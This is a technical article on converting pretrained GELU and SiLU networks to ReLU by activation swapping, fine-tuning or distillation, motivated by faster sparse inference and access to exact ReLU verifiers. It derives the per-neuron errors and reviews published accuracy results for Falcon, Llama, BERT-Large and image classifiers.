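# Converting pretrained smooth-activation networks to ReLU by fine-tuning and distillation

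## Smooth activations, ReLU and what an exact verifier does

A neural network alternates linear maps with a simple nonlinear activation function, which acts on one number at a time. For years the usual choice was ReLU, max(0, x), which is linear on each side of a kink at zero. Most current language models instead use smooth activations, which have no kink. ReLU still has two practical advantages. The tools that can prove facts about a network's behaviour were developed around ReLU, and ReLU networks can take less compute to run because many of their neurons output exactly zero.

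Either advantage is a reason to convert a network already trained with a smooth activation into a ReLU network. Relufication swaps the activation inside the trained model, then trains the model further to recover the performance lost in the swap. Distillation leaves the original network unchanged and trains a second network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of the first, the teacher. The student can use ReLU from the start.

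### Feed-forward layers and their activations

A plain feed-forward layer multiplies its input vector by a matrix, usually adds a bias, applies the activation to each entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. Each entry in the middle is a neuron, and the number a neuron receives before the activation acts on it is its pre-activation. Writing z for the pre-activation, the three activations that matter here are:

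- ReLU(z) = max(0, z)
- GELU(z) = z·Φ(z), where Φ is the distribution function of the standard normal
- SiLU(z) = z·σ(z), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the sigmoid

*Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) derives GELU as the average result of a random mask that keeps z with probability Φ(z) and otherwise replaces it with zero. *Sigmoid-Weighted Linear Units for Neural Network Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning* (Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya, 2017) proposes SiLU for agents that play Tetris and Atari games. *ReLU Strikes Back* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2023) puts GELU, SiLU and ReLU in one family, z·σ(βz), where β = 1 gives SiLU, β = 1.7 approximates GELU well, and the function approaches ReLU as β goes to infinity.

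ReLU, GELU and SiLU nearly agree for pre-activations far from zero, but differ around zero and on the negative side. At z = −2, ReLU gives 0, GELU about −0.05 and SiLU about −0.24. SiLU reaches its minimum of roughly −0.28 near z = −1.28, then rises towards zero as z decreases further, without reaching it. So a smooth neuron's output can be close to zero but is almost never exactly zero.

Language models have mostly moved on from the plain layer to a gated one with three matrices. For an input x it computes

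y = D(A(Gx) ⊙ Ux)

where A is the activation and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. G is the gate projection, U the up projection and D the down projection. With SiLU as A the layer is called SwiGLU, with GELU it is GEGLU, and with ReLU it is ReGLU. These designs come from Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, who compared them on a task of filling in missing text, with the number of parameters held constant. Log-perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell from 1.677 for the plain ReLU layer to 1.636 for SwiGLU and 1.633 for GEGLU. But ReGLU reached 1.645, and the plain layers with GELU and SiLU did no better than plain ReLU. On these numbers most of the gain came from the gate and very little from the smoothness, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to put ReLU back. (Shazeer offered no explanation for any of it and credited "divine benevolence".)

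The field settled on the smooth version anyway. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) notes that the PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen model families all adopted SwiGLU. One exception is Nemotron-H, an 8-billion-parameter model that uses the square of ReLU. *BitSparse* (2026) found that about 93% of Nemotron-H's feed-forward activations were zero.

### The verification problem

Verifying a network f means proving that a property P(f(x)) holds for every input x in a region C. The region is usually a box of radius ε around a data point x₀, which contains every input whose coordinates each differ from those of x₀ by at most ε. For a classifier, the usual property is that the label stays the same across the box. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) expresses this with a single margin function h(x), the score of the correct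 class minus the highest score among the others. The verifier must show that h(x) > 0 everywhere in C.

Other properties don't involve labels. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied 45 small networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for aircraft. They proved, among other things, that the system always reports "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. Testing can't prove this, because a continuous region contains infinitely many inputs.

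Given enough time, a complete (or exact) verifier either proves the property or returns a counterexample, a specific input in the region that breaks it. An incomplete verifier can prove some true properties and has to answer "unknown" on the rest. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual competition that both kinds enter. One deliberately basic entrant, SuperSimple, searches for a counterexample, then computes bounds on the output, and reports "unknown" if the bounds are too loose. The competition stops every run at a time limit, so a complete verifier can run out of time before reaching an answer, and it then scores zero, the same as for an "unknown".

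### Two ReLU neurons by hand

*Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2020) gives an example network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −2 and 2, and two hidden neurons. The neurons' pre-activations are p = x₁ + x₂ and q = −x₁ − x₂, and their outputs are a = max(0, p) and b = max(0, q). The network's output is y = −a − b, and the property to prove is y > −5.

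The method that takes the least computation propagates intervals through the network. Both p and q lie between −4 and 4, so a and b lie between 0 and 4, and y lies between −8 and 0. This range is too wide to rule out −5, because the interval calculation doesn't account for p and q being opposites, which prevents a and b from both being large.

An exact method recovers this by considering cases. Each neuron is either on (its pre-activation is at least zero and passes through unchanged) or off (its pre-activation is at most zero and its output is zero). Once both neurons' states are fixed, the rest of the problem is linear, so minimising y is a linear program, which standard solvers handle efficiently.

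| a | b | Inputs allowed | y | Smallest y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | off | x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 | −(x₁ + x₂) | −4, at (2, 2) |
| off | on | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 | x₁ + x₂ | −4, at (−2, −2) |
| on | on | x₁ + x₂ = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| off | off | x₁ + x₂ = 0 | 0 | 0 |

The four cases cover every input in the box, and the smallest value in any of them is −4, so the property holds. If the property had been y > −3, the first case would have produced the counterexample (2, 2).

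The same argument works for any network of plain ReLU layers. Such a network is piecewise linear, meaning that its input space splits into finitely many polyhedral regions and the network computes an affine function (a linear map plus a constant) on each. A network with n neurons has up to 2ⁿ combinations of on and off, which is too many to check one by one for the collision-avoidance networks, which have 300 neurons each. Exact verifiers differ mainly in how they avoid checking every combination.

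**Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP)** gives each neuron a variable δ that must be 0 or 1. For the first neuron the constraints are a ≥ 0, a ≥ p, a ≤ 4δ and a ≤ p + 4(1 − δ), where the 4s come from the bounds on p. Setting δ = 0 forces a = 0, and setting δ = 1 forces a = p. The integer variables now encode the case split, so a general-purpose optimiser can solve the problem. They also make it hard. Without them it would be solvable in polynomial time, as the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) points out. The same book notes that a neuron needs no δ if it is on for every input in the region, or off for every one.

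**Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT)** pairs a search engine for true-or-false choices with a solver for linear arithmetic. Together they look for a counterexample, here an assignment with y ≤ −5, and the property holds if none exists. A naive encoding writes each ReLU as "off or on", and the engine enumerates the combinations. Reluplex, built by Katz and colleagues, postpones these choices. On the example, it starts with every variable at zero, then sets a = 1 and b = 4 to reach y = −5, which violates both ReLU equations. It repairs the second neuron by setting q = 4. To satisfy the linear constraints, it then moves the inputs to (−2, −2), where p = −4 and the first neuron should output 0 but still has the value 1. Reluplex continues making repairs and splits a neuron into its on and off cases only when later steps keep undoing the repairs to that neuron.

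**Branch and bound** is the most general description, and Bunel and colleagues show that the SMT tools Reluplex and Planet are both instances of it. The procedure computes a lower bound on y over the current region. If the bound is above the threshold, the region is verified. Otherwise, the procedure splits the region in two and repeats on each half, stopping early if it finds a counterexample.

To get a bound, the verifier relaxes each ReLU by replacing its equation with looser linear constraints. Reluplex's relaxation keeps only a ≥ p, a ≥ 0 and a ≤ 4, and likewise for b. This allows a = b = 4, so the lower bound on y is −8 and the verifier needs to split. It can split on the first neuron. If that neuron is off, then a = 0 and b is at most 4, so y ≥ −4. If it is on, then p ≥ 0, so q ≤ 0, the second neuron must be off, and again y ≥ −4. This takes two subproblems instead of the four in the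 table.

A better relaxation proves the property without any split. Planet adds the constraints a ≤ (p + 4)/2 and b ≤ (q + 4)/2. Since q = −p, the right-hand sides add up to 4, so y ≥ −4, which completes the proof. (Bunel and colleagues print −3 for this bound, which must be a mistake, since the input (2, 2) gives −4.) Good bounds save work on large networks in the same way, by ruling out whole families of cases before the verifier has to list them. In the worst case the number of cases is still exponential, and the general problem is NP-complete.

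### Why a smooth neuron has no such list

Replacing ReLU with SiLU in the same two neurons gives the output y = −s·tanh(s/2), where s = x₁ + x₂. Its smallest value on the box is about −3.86, so the property y > −5 still holds, with a slightly larger margin than before. But the table no longer applies, because knowing that p is positive only narrows the part of the curve to consider and doesn't make the neuron linear. SiLU is not a straight line on any interval, however short. Neither is GELU, which Hendrycks and Gimpel say "exhibits curvature at all points".

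Branch and bound still runs on a network with smooth activations, but each split achieves less. The verifier encloses the curve between two straight lines over the neuron's current interval, and the gap between the lines is the error. Halving a short interval cuts the gap to about a quarter, but never to zero. With ReLU, one split at zero makes the neuron exactly linear on both sides, so it never needs splitting again. With a smooth activation, the verifier also has to choose where to split. Shi and colleagues choose split points in advance by minimising the area between the enclosing lines for many possible intervals, and store them in a lookup table for use during verification.

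A smooth network can still be verified if the property holds with some margin, because enough splitting can tighten the bounds until they clear the threshold. However, the procedure is not guaranteed to finish. A ReLU network has finitely many cases to check, and once every neuron is fixed as on or off, a linear program gives the exact answer. For a smooth network, the subproblems remain approximations however far the splitting goes, so the procedure may never decide if the true minimum is exactly at the threshold.

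### Two reasons to convert

The first reason for converting a trained network is speed. In a gated layer, a neuron whose gate output is exactly zero contributes nothing, so the computer can skip one row of the up projection and one column of the down projection. Lomeli, Groudiev and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Model Casting and Low-Parameter Gating* that if a share s of the gate outputs is zero, the arithmetic in the layer falls by a factor of 3/(3 − 2s), which is 2.5 at 90% zeros. The factor can't exceed 3, because the gate projection has to run in full to find the zeros. SiLU produces no exact zeros, so a standard SwiGLU model doesn't get this speedup.

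The second reason is access to exact ReLU verifiers. In *Refactoring Neural Networks for Verification* (2019), Shriver, Xu and colleagues observed that verifiers keep falling behind the latest architectures. Reluplex, for example, accepted only fully connected layers with ReLU. They proposed distilling the original network into a simpler one that the chosen verifier could read. This removed obstacles such as convolutional layers, residual connections and excessive size, but they hardly dealt with smooth activations.

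That access is still useful in 2026, but less so than before. Among the entrants that Ladner and colleagues list, Bright supports only ReLU activations and nnenum targets ReLU networks, while the winner, α,β-CROWN, handles a wide range of nonlinear functions. Most of the competition's benchmark networks still use ReLU, and in one benchmark the ReLUs come from a kind of conversion. To verify a controller for a simulated quadrotor, the α,β-CROWN team trained a small ReLU network to approximate the aircraft's equations of motion, which removed the trigonometric functions from the problem.

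Most conversion work has aimed to make models faster. Mirzadeh and colleagues, who coined the word "relufication", wanted inference to take less computation on devices with limited resources. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) surveys follow-up methods, among them TurboSparse and ProSparse, that try to produce more zero activations. *Stochastic activations* (2025) switches models from SiLU to ReLU late in training so that a processor can avoid fetching weights it won't use. These papers therefore measure how often neurons are zero on typical inputs, whereas exact verification depends on whether a neuron can change state anywhere in the region. The two goals can even require different activation functions. Lomeli and colleagues replace SiLU with a function that is zero for negative pre-activations and identical to SiLU for positive ones. This produces all the zeros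 a fast implementation needs, but an exact ReLU verifier would still have to handle a curve on the positive side.

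## What replacing the activation does before any retraining

Replacing GELU or SiLU with ReLU leaves every weight unchanged. The damage depends on how much ReLU differs from the original function at each pre-activation value, and on how many pre-activations fall where the difference is large.

### The error at a single neuron

The error follows from the definitions alone. For positive x, GELU(x) − ReLU(x) = xΦ(x) − x, which equals −xΦ(−x). For negative x, ReLU outputs zero and the difference is just xΦ(x). One expression covers both cases:

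GELU(x) − ReLU(x) = −|x|·Φ(−|x|)

The difference GELU(x) − ReLU(x) is never positive, and it takes the same value at x and −x. Replacing GELU with ReLU therefore removes GELU's small negative tail and also raises the output for positive inputs, which accounts for half of the error. The gap is widest near x = ±0.75, at about 0.170. At x = 0.75, GELU outputs 0.58 and ReLU outputs 0.75.

The same steps give a gap of −|x|·σ(−|x|) for SiLU, which reaches a maximum size of about 0.278 near |x| = 1.28. This gap also shrinks more slowly than GELU's as |x| grows. At x = −4, GELU is within 0.0002 of zero, while SiLU outputs −0.072.

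*Searching for Activation Functions* (2017) introduced the family xσ(βx) under the name Swish. With u = βx, its gap from ReLU is |u|·σ(−|u|)/β, which reaches a maximum of 0.278/β at |x| = 1.28/β. Raising β reduces the gap's height and width in the same proportion. At β = 1.7, where Swish approximates GELU, the maximum gap is 0.164, at |x| = 0.75.

### The shift in the mean

Because the error always has the same sign, it doesn't average out over inputs. If a neuron's pre-activations follow a standard normal distribution, its average output is 1/(2√π) ≈ 0.282 with GELU and 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399 with ReLU, so the swap raises the average by 0.117. Replacing SiLU raises it by 0.192.

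The next layer adds these shifts up. For a neuron with 1,000 inputs, each with a weight of size 0.01, the pre-activation moves by 1.17 if all the weights are positive, but typically by only about 0.04 if their signs are random.

Changing the next layer's bias can cancel the average shift. If that layer computes Wa + b from activations a, and m is the vector of average increases in a, then replacing b with b − Wm restores the layer's original average output. For one GELU neuron with normally distributed input, this correction removes about 85% of the mean squared error. The remaining error has a standard deviation of 0.049, about a twelfth of the GELU output's.

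That remainder depends on the input, so no constant can remove it. The correction improves the average but makes the error larger for some inputs. The neuron's contribution is still 0.053 too high at |x| = 0.75, and it is now 0.117 too low at zero and far from zero, where the uncorrected swap was nearly exact.

All of this is a derivation, but the bias trick has been used in pruning, where small activations are set to zero to save computation. Chua, Pan and Jain (2024), in *Post-Training Statistical Calibration for Higher Activation Sparsity*, noticed that the GELU outputs of Falcon-7B cluster around a value other than zero. By subtracting that value and adding its effect back through the bias, they could zero 50.3% of the entries with a 1% relative drop in task scores, up from 30.5% without the shift. Much of the harm from zeroing GELU outputs therefore seems to be a constant that a bias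 can absorb. A ReLU swap zeroes many of the same outputs, so it should benefit too, though they did not test that.

In practice m would come from data, since real pre-activations are not standard normal. *Post-training deep neural network pruning via layer-wise calibration* (2021) computes its bias corrections from the original model's activations, with no fine-tuning. It also describes an alternative that corrects the first layer, measures the second layer's shift in the corrected model, and repeats this for each later layer. For pruned weights, correcting all layers from a single pass was good enough. A single pass may work less well for the ReLU swap, because each layer's error changes the pre-activations that the next layer receives.

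Gated layers need a different correction because the error in the gate is multiplied by the up vector Ux. Its average effect on the output is D·diag(m)·Ux, which changes with the input x. *RoShift* (Song, Seo and colleagues, 2026) precomputes a matrix of this form after recentring SiLU outputs, again for pruning. The matrix is smaller than the layer's own three, but it adds a multiplication for every token. A constant bias would probably help little, since the up vector can have either sign. Chua and colleagues found that the products entering the down projection of gated models were already centred on zero, and they left those layers unshifted.

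### Where the pre-activations lie

Real networks differ a lot in how many pre-activations fall near zero. Mirzadeh and colleagues recorded the pre-activations of Falcon 7B, which uses GELU, and Llama 7B, which uses SwiGLU. They then replaced the activation function in both models with ReLU and fine-tuned on 30 billion tokens. The distribution of pre-activations barely changed, so the share of zeros after conversion can be predicted before any training. That share was 94% for Falcon and 62% for Llama.

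A much larger share of Llama's pre-activations lies just above zero. Mirzadeh and colleagues estimated that moving ReLU's threshold from 0 to 1 would zero about 95% of them, which implies that roughly 30% lie between 0 and 1. Over that range, the difference between SiLU and ReLU grows from 0 to 0.27.

If a GELU neuron's pre-activations are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, replacing GELU with ReLU raises its average output by 0.117 and zeroes half of its outputs. If the mean is −2 instead, the average rises by 0.062, and ReLU zeroes 98% of the outputs. A distribution well below zero therefore gives a smaller error and more zeros than one concentrated around zero, where small changes to the weights also switch more neurons on or off.

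Falcon only partly fits the first kind. Because 94% of its pre-activations are negative, the cluster that Chua and colleagues found in its GELU outputs almost certainly lies in the dip between −0.17 and 0. They saw the cluster most clearly in the deeper blocks, so many pre-activations there must be close enough to zero for the swap to matter.

The two models also differ in architecture and training data, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the activation. To isolate it, Mirzadeh and colleagues trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model from scratch with each of four activations: SiLU, GELU, the β = 8 variant and ReLU. The pre-activation distributions started out identical but diverged during training, becoming more concentrated around zero the closer the activation was to ReLU. A converted model therefore keeps a distribution that its smooth activation helped to shape, at least through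 a short fine-tuning run.

### Negative weight drift

Shvetsov, Serkov and colleagues (2026), in *Bug or Feature²*, offer an explanation for why most pre-activations are negative in the first place. Write a network's output as the sum over neurons of vⱼ·ReLU(pⱼ), where pⱼ is a pre-activation and the vector vⱼ collects the effect of all later weights. For squared error against a target y, the gradient with respect to an active neuron's pre-activation pᵢ is

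Σⱼ (vᵢ·vⱼ)·ReLU(pⱼ) − vᵢ·y

At initialisation the later weights are random with mean zero and independent of the target, so the last term averages to zero. In the sum, ReLU outputs are never negative, vᵢ·vᵢ is positive, and the other products vᵢ·vⱼ are non-negative on average. The expected gradient is therefore positive, and gradient descent lowers pᵢ. Roughly, an untrained neuron shifts the output in an arbitrary direction, which adds to the error on average, so gradient descent reduces the neuron's contribution.

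The gradient for each incoming weight is this quantity times the previous layer's output, which is also non-negative under ReLU. The weights and the pre-activations they produce therefore drift downwards. The drift slows as the loss falls.

The theorem applies at initialisation to ReLU networks with independent, zero-mean random weights and no normalisation that subtracts the mean. For cross-entropy loss, it holds only approximately, when outputs are near zero. Shvetsov and colleagues argue informally that the drift continues into early training, and they rely on experiments for GELU and SiLU. In a small fully connected network, the drift appeared with all three activations even on random data, which suggests that optimisation causes it.

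In most of their trained networks, between 60% and 80% of pre-activations were negative. With GELU the share was 64% for a plain fully connected network, 70% for the vision model MaxViT-Tiny and 89% for a 124-million-parameter GPT. A ResNet with batch normalisation, which does subtract the mean, had only 43%. (Their conversion experiment lists 58% for a GELU ResNet and doesn't explain the difference.)

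Shvetsov and colleagues also converted three GELU networks to ReLU with one epoch of fine-tuning. The share of negative values rose from 63% to 70% in the fully connected network and from 70% to 74% in MaxViT-Tiny, and stayed at 58% in the ResNet. These results agree with the Falcon and Llama histograms. They conclude that conversion barely changes the weights, but a stable share of negative values is only indirect evidence for that.

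Drift can't fully explain why so many pre-activations are negative. MaxViT-Tiny's weights drifted slightly upwards under GELU and SiLU, yet 70% of its pre-activations were negative. Drift also doesn't explain why Llama has far fewer negative pre-activations than Falcon, since Llama's normalisation doesn't subtract the mean and should let the drift reach the pre-activations. For conversion, the measured share of negative pre-activations matters more than its cause, and it varies too much between architectures to assume a value.

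### Abrupt and gradual swaps

In *λ-GELU*, Pérez-Corral, Fernández-Hernández and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of swapping in ReLU without updating weights or correcting biases. They compared this with a gradual approach based on xΦ(λx), which is GELU at λ = 1 and approaches ReLU as λ grows. After the first quarter of training, they raised λ steadily towards 160. They chose 160 based on the area between the smooth gate Φ(λx) and a hard step, which is 2/(λ√(2π)), or 0.005 at λ = 160. At this λ, the activation differs from ReLU by at most 0.170/160, about 0.001.

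| Network and dataset | GELU | GELU, then swapped | Annealed | Annealed, then swapped | ReLU throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, Adult | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Fully connected, Fashion-MNIST | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| DeiT-Tiny, TinyImageNet | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

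The table shows validation accuracies. The abrupt swap lowers accuracy by three to seven points, which is mild for a change to every neuron in the network. Annealing avoids most of that drop, except on Adult, where the annealing itself lowers accuracy by four points. The two-point drop that remains on CIFAR-100 is odd for a gap of 0.001. A likely reason is that Pérez-Corral and colleagues swapped at the checkpoint with the best validation score, which may come before λ reaches its target. Training with ReLU from the start (last column) did about as well as the method or better on all five tasks.

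Language models fare much worse. Pérez-Corral and colleagues report, without giving numbers, that GPT-2 deteriorated severely after the swap, with or without annealing. They attribute the deterioration to transformers being more sensitive, but DeiT-Tiny is also a transformer and lost only three points.

*Stochastic activations* reports the effect on larger language models. During training, each negative pre-activation went through SiLU or ReLU with equal probability, and positive ones always went through ReLU. Switching entirely to ReLU after training still raised the validation loss from 2.145 to 2.507 in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and from 1.999 to 2.889 in one with 3 billion. Using only ReLU for the last 5% of training removed nearly all of this increase.

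*PEA* (Utasi, 2022) describes an earlier method that blends the two functions as α·ReLU(x) + (1 − α)·GELU(x), where Swish or another smooth activation can replace GELU. The height of the gap between the blend and ReLU shrinks in proportion to 1 − α, but its width stays the same, whereas raising β or λ also narrows the gap. Utasi kept α at 0 for five epochs, raised it linearly to 1 over the next 110, and finished with five epochs of pure ReLU. A second version picks one of the two functions at random, with ReLU's probability rising on the same schedule. On ImageNet, the resulting ReLU networks scored 0.2 to 0.8 points higher than networks trained with ReLU throughout.

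All three methods change every layer together. They also start from an untrained network, so they require control of the original training run. They provide evidence about gradual replacement in general, but they have not been tested on models that are already trained.

### What ReLU does to the gradient

The swap also changes how the network can learn afterwards. ReLU's slope is 1 above zero and 0 below, while the smooth activations have some slope almost everywhere. At x = −1, the slope is 0.07 for SiLU and −0.08 for GELU, which is negative because GELU reaches its minimum to the right of that point.

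When a ReLU neuron is off for an input, its incoming weights receive no gradient from that input, and its outgoing weights receive none because the neuron's output is zero. A neuron that is off for every training input is dead, and only changes in earlier layers can make it active again. In a gated layer, if a gate is always off, the matching row of the up projection also receives no gradient.

A converted network risks dead neurons from its first training step, since most of its pre-activations are already negative. But a neuron that outputs zero for 95% of tokens still receives gradient from the other 5%. Only neurons whose pre-activations were never positive die immediately, and their outputs under GELU were always between −0.17 and 0.

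It is unclear how much dead neurons degrade a model's performance. In *Stochastic activations*, 1.5-billion-parameter models trained from scratch had a loss of 2.161 with ReLU and 2.122 with SiLU, and the paper suggests the missing gradient as one plausible reason for the difference. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* found equivalent loss for the two activations at the same size, with slightly better task accuracy for SiLU.

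Some variants keep a training signal for negative inputs while still using plain ReLU at inference. NoisyReLU adds noise to negative pre-activations during training, and another method uses a smooth function's slope in the backward pass only. When Shvetsov and colleagues converted their ResNet, NoisyReLU did slightly worse than plain ReLU. *Stochastic activations* reports that when models were switched from SiLU to ReLU late in training, the loss jumped and then fell again quickly, without a warm-up or an optimiser reset. Enough neurons evidently stay active for ordinary training to reverse much of the increase in loss.

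## How much performance fine-tuning restores

Fine-tuning restores most of the accuracy a model loses when its activations are replaced with ReLU. In the best-known evidence, from Mirzadeh and colleagues, converted Falcon and Llama models scored within about two points of the originals. It is harder to tell how much of the remaining gap ReLU causes, because conversion also trains the model on new data at a new learning rate. The tests are also narrow, mostly short multiple-choice questions, and the models date from 2023.

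### The two-stage recipe

Stage 1 simply replaces the GELU in Falcon 7B and the SiLU on the gate in Llama 7B with ReLU. Mirzadeh and colleagues then resumed ordinary next-token training on 30 billion tokens of RefinedWeb, a filtered collection of web pages. They followed each model's original pretraining recipe but held the learning rate fixed at 1.5 × 10⁻⁵.

Stage 2 applies ReLU to the normalised vectors that enter the transformer's attention and feed-forward parts, where the original model had no activation function. The matrix multiplications that follow can then skip the zeros. These multiplications make up about 55% of the model's computation, compared with roughly 30% for the down projection, whose input stage 1 already makes sparse. Stage 2 training used 50 billion tokens.

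Normalised vectors have entries of both signs, so the added ReLUs set about half of them to zero. This is a larger change than replacing SiLU with ReLU, since the two functions never differ by more than 0.28. The added ReLUs also don't help verification, because they replace no smooth activation and give the verifier more kinks to split on, so stage 1 is the relevant result for that purpose.

Llama's pretraining used 1 trillion tokens, and the two stages used 3% and 5% as many. A common estimate is that training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so stage 1 takes about 1.3 × 10²¹ operations for a 7-billion-parameter model. One Nvidia H100 processor running at 40% of its peak speed would need roughly 900 hours. That is much less compute than pretraining, but far more than a typical small fine-tuning job.

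### Accuracy, sparsity and compute

The accuracies below are averages over nine tests, which the models took zero-shot, meaning without worked examples in the prompt.

| Model | Average accuracy | Zeros entering the down projection | Billion operations per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B, original | 66.8% | 1% | 6.6 |
| Falcon 7B, stage 1 | 65.2% | 94% | 4.1 |
| Falcon 7B, stage 2 | 64.8% | 95% | 2.2 |
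| Llama 7B, original | 68.4% | 0% | 6.6 |
| Llama 7B, stage 1 | 67.1% | 62% | 4.8 |
| Llama 7B, stage 2 | 66.4% | 65% | 2.9 |

Falcon loses 1.6 points in stage 1 and Llama loses 1.3. These losses look slightly smaller than they are, because seven of the nine tests offer a fixed set of answers and random guessing would average about 28%. As a share of the score above guessing, Falcon loses about 4% in stage 1 and Llama about 3%. After stage 2, both have lost about 5%.

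The drops behind the average also vary widely between tests. A third of Falcon's stage 1 drop comes from LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, where its score fell from 74.5 to 69.2. Llama lost only 1.6 points on LAMBADA. Its largest drop was on WinoGrande, a test of what a pronoun refers to, where its score fell from 69.8 to 67.1. Scores on TriviaQA, which tests recall of facts, hardly changed for either model. TriviaQA, like LAMBADA, has no answer choices, so that format doesn't explain Falcon's drop on LAMBADA.

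Earlier versions of the paper by Mirzadeh and colleagues overstate the original Llama's score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a plausible continuation. The first version gives 69.9, against 55.2 after stage 1, which would be a loss of almost 15 points. The conference version corrects the original's score to 56.9, so the loss is 1.7 points. The printed averages support the correction. With 56.9, the nine scores average 68.5, close to the 68.4 in the table, while 69.9 would raise the average by about a point and a half.

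A small loss of accuracy can still be worthwhile for someone who wants speed, because the alternative is often a smaller model. Mirzadeh and colleagues also applied stage 2 to OPT, a family of models that already used ReLU in its feed-forward layers. The 2.7-billion-parameter OPT then scored 53.1% with 1.1 billion operations per token, while the unmodified 1.3-billion-parameter OPT scored 50.7% with 1.3 billion. Someone verifying the model doesn't benefit in the same way, because conversion leaves the number of neurons unchanged.

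### Separating ReLU from the new data

Comparing a converted model with its original mixes two effects. A control can separate them. The right control is the same model, fine-tuned on the same data with the same settings, but with a smooth activation. The loss then splits into two parts:

original − converted = (original − control) + (control − converted)

The first bracket is the effect of the extra training, and the second is the effect of ReLU. The first is negative if the extra training improves the model. In that case, comparing the ReLU model directly with the original understates the performance lost by switching to ReLU.

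Mirzadeh and colleagues fine-tuned OPT 6.7B, Falcon and Llama with each of ReLU, GELU and SiLU, and concluded that the choice of activation had no significant effect on zero-shot accuracy. They present this comparison as a chart, without a table of scores for the GELU and SiLU versions. The exact scores they give are for a different test, MMLU, which consists of four-option exam questions across many subjects. The models saw five worked examples before answering.

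| Model | SiLU | GELU | ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 26.4% | 27.7% | 27.9% |
| Llama 7B | 35.1% | 35.9% | 34.7% |

The Falcon row is almost no evidence of how much performance fine-tuning restores. All three versions score close to the 25% expected from guessing, so there was little performance to lose.

The Llama row is more useful but has a complication. The paper's caption describes the models as fine-tuned, but the workshop version by Mirzadeh and colleagues lists 35.1% for Llama with SiLU and 27.7% for Falcon with GELU in the rows for the unconverted models. Those two scores may therefore belong to the originals. That would leave the GELU version as the only certain control for Llama, and ReLU trails it by 1.2 points, three times the gap to SiLU. (GELU is itself a replacement in Llama, though a milder one.)

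MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so each score has a standard error of roughly 0.4 points from the choice of questions alone. The 0.4-point gap to SiLU is well within that noise, but the 1.2-point gap to GELU is harder to attribute to it. The gap to GELU also varies by subject, with ReLU scoring 34.8% on the humanities questions against 38.4% for GELU, but 1.8 points higher in science and mathematics. A single training run for each activation can't show whether this pattern would repeat.

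RefinedWeb was the Falcon team's own training set, so stage 1 mostly gave Falcon more of what it had already seen. Falcon still lost slightly more performance than Llama, so unfamiliar data is an unlikely explanation for its loss. The training settings could still be partly responsible, because the learning rate was fixed and models usually improve when it falls towards zero at the end of training.

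OPT had no smooth activation to replace, so any accuracy it lost in stage 2 must have come from the added ReLUs or the extra training. The 6.7-billion-parameter model's average score fell from 59.8% to 58.6%, and its score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, fell from 68.4% to 63.0%. Falcon and Llama also lost about five points on BoolQ by the end of stage 2, and much of that drop probably did not come from replacing GELU or SiLU.

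Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the remaining gap may come partly from fine-tuning rather than from the activation. The evidence is consistent with that, but also with ReLU lowering Llama's score by about a point. Publishing the zero-shot scores of the smooth-activation controls would do much to resolve the question.

### BERT-Large and three image classifiers

An earlier conversion avoids the problem of new data. In *MoEfication*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2021) wanted to divide feed-forward layers into groups of neurons and run only the groups relevant to each input. This requires neurons that output exact zeros, but BERT-Large, an older language model used mainly for classification, has GELU activations. So they loaded its weights into a ReLU version and continued pretraining on Wikipedia and BookCorpus, with every setting unchanged.

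After 400 steps, about 4% of the roughly 10,000 used in pretraining, the converted model's pretraining loss was close to the original's. It scored 93.1% on SST-2, a test of recognizing positive film reviews, compared with 93.5% for the original. On MNLI, a test of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the scores were 84.8% and 85.2%. The SST-2 difference amounts to three or four of the 872 sentences in the development set, and neither difference is clear evidence that conversion reduced accuracy.

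Unlike Llama and Falcon, however, BERT had a further round of training on each classification task after the conversion, which gave its weights another chance to adapt. Both tasks are also easy by current standards. The converted model recovered despite high sparsity, with more than 80% of inputs activating fewer than 10% of its neurons.

Image classifiers recover about as well. The table gives the accuracies from the one-epoch conversions by Shvetsov and colleagues, who also trained the same architectures with ReLU from the start. (An epoch is one pass through the training data.)

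| Network | GELU | Converted to ReLU | ReLU from the start | Zeros after conversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 51.49% | 51.55% | 46.6% | 70% |
| ResNet-18 | 94.03% | 93.05% | 93.8% | 58% |
| MaxViT-Tiny | 70.30% | 70.15% | 69.6% | 74% |

The fully connected network and MaxViT-Tiny recovered almost completely. ResNet-18 lost 0.98 points of accuracy, which raised its error rate from 5.97% to 6.95%, or about one extra mistake for every six it already made. It also ended up less accurate than the ResNet that had used ReLU throughout. ResNet-18 had the smallest share of negative pre-activations, which fits the idea that swapping the activation function does more harm when many values lie near zero. But the fully connected network had only a slightly larger share and lost nothing, so this can't be the whole explanation.

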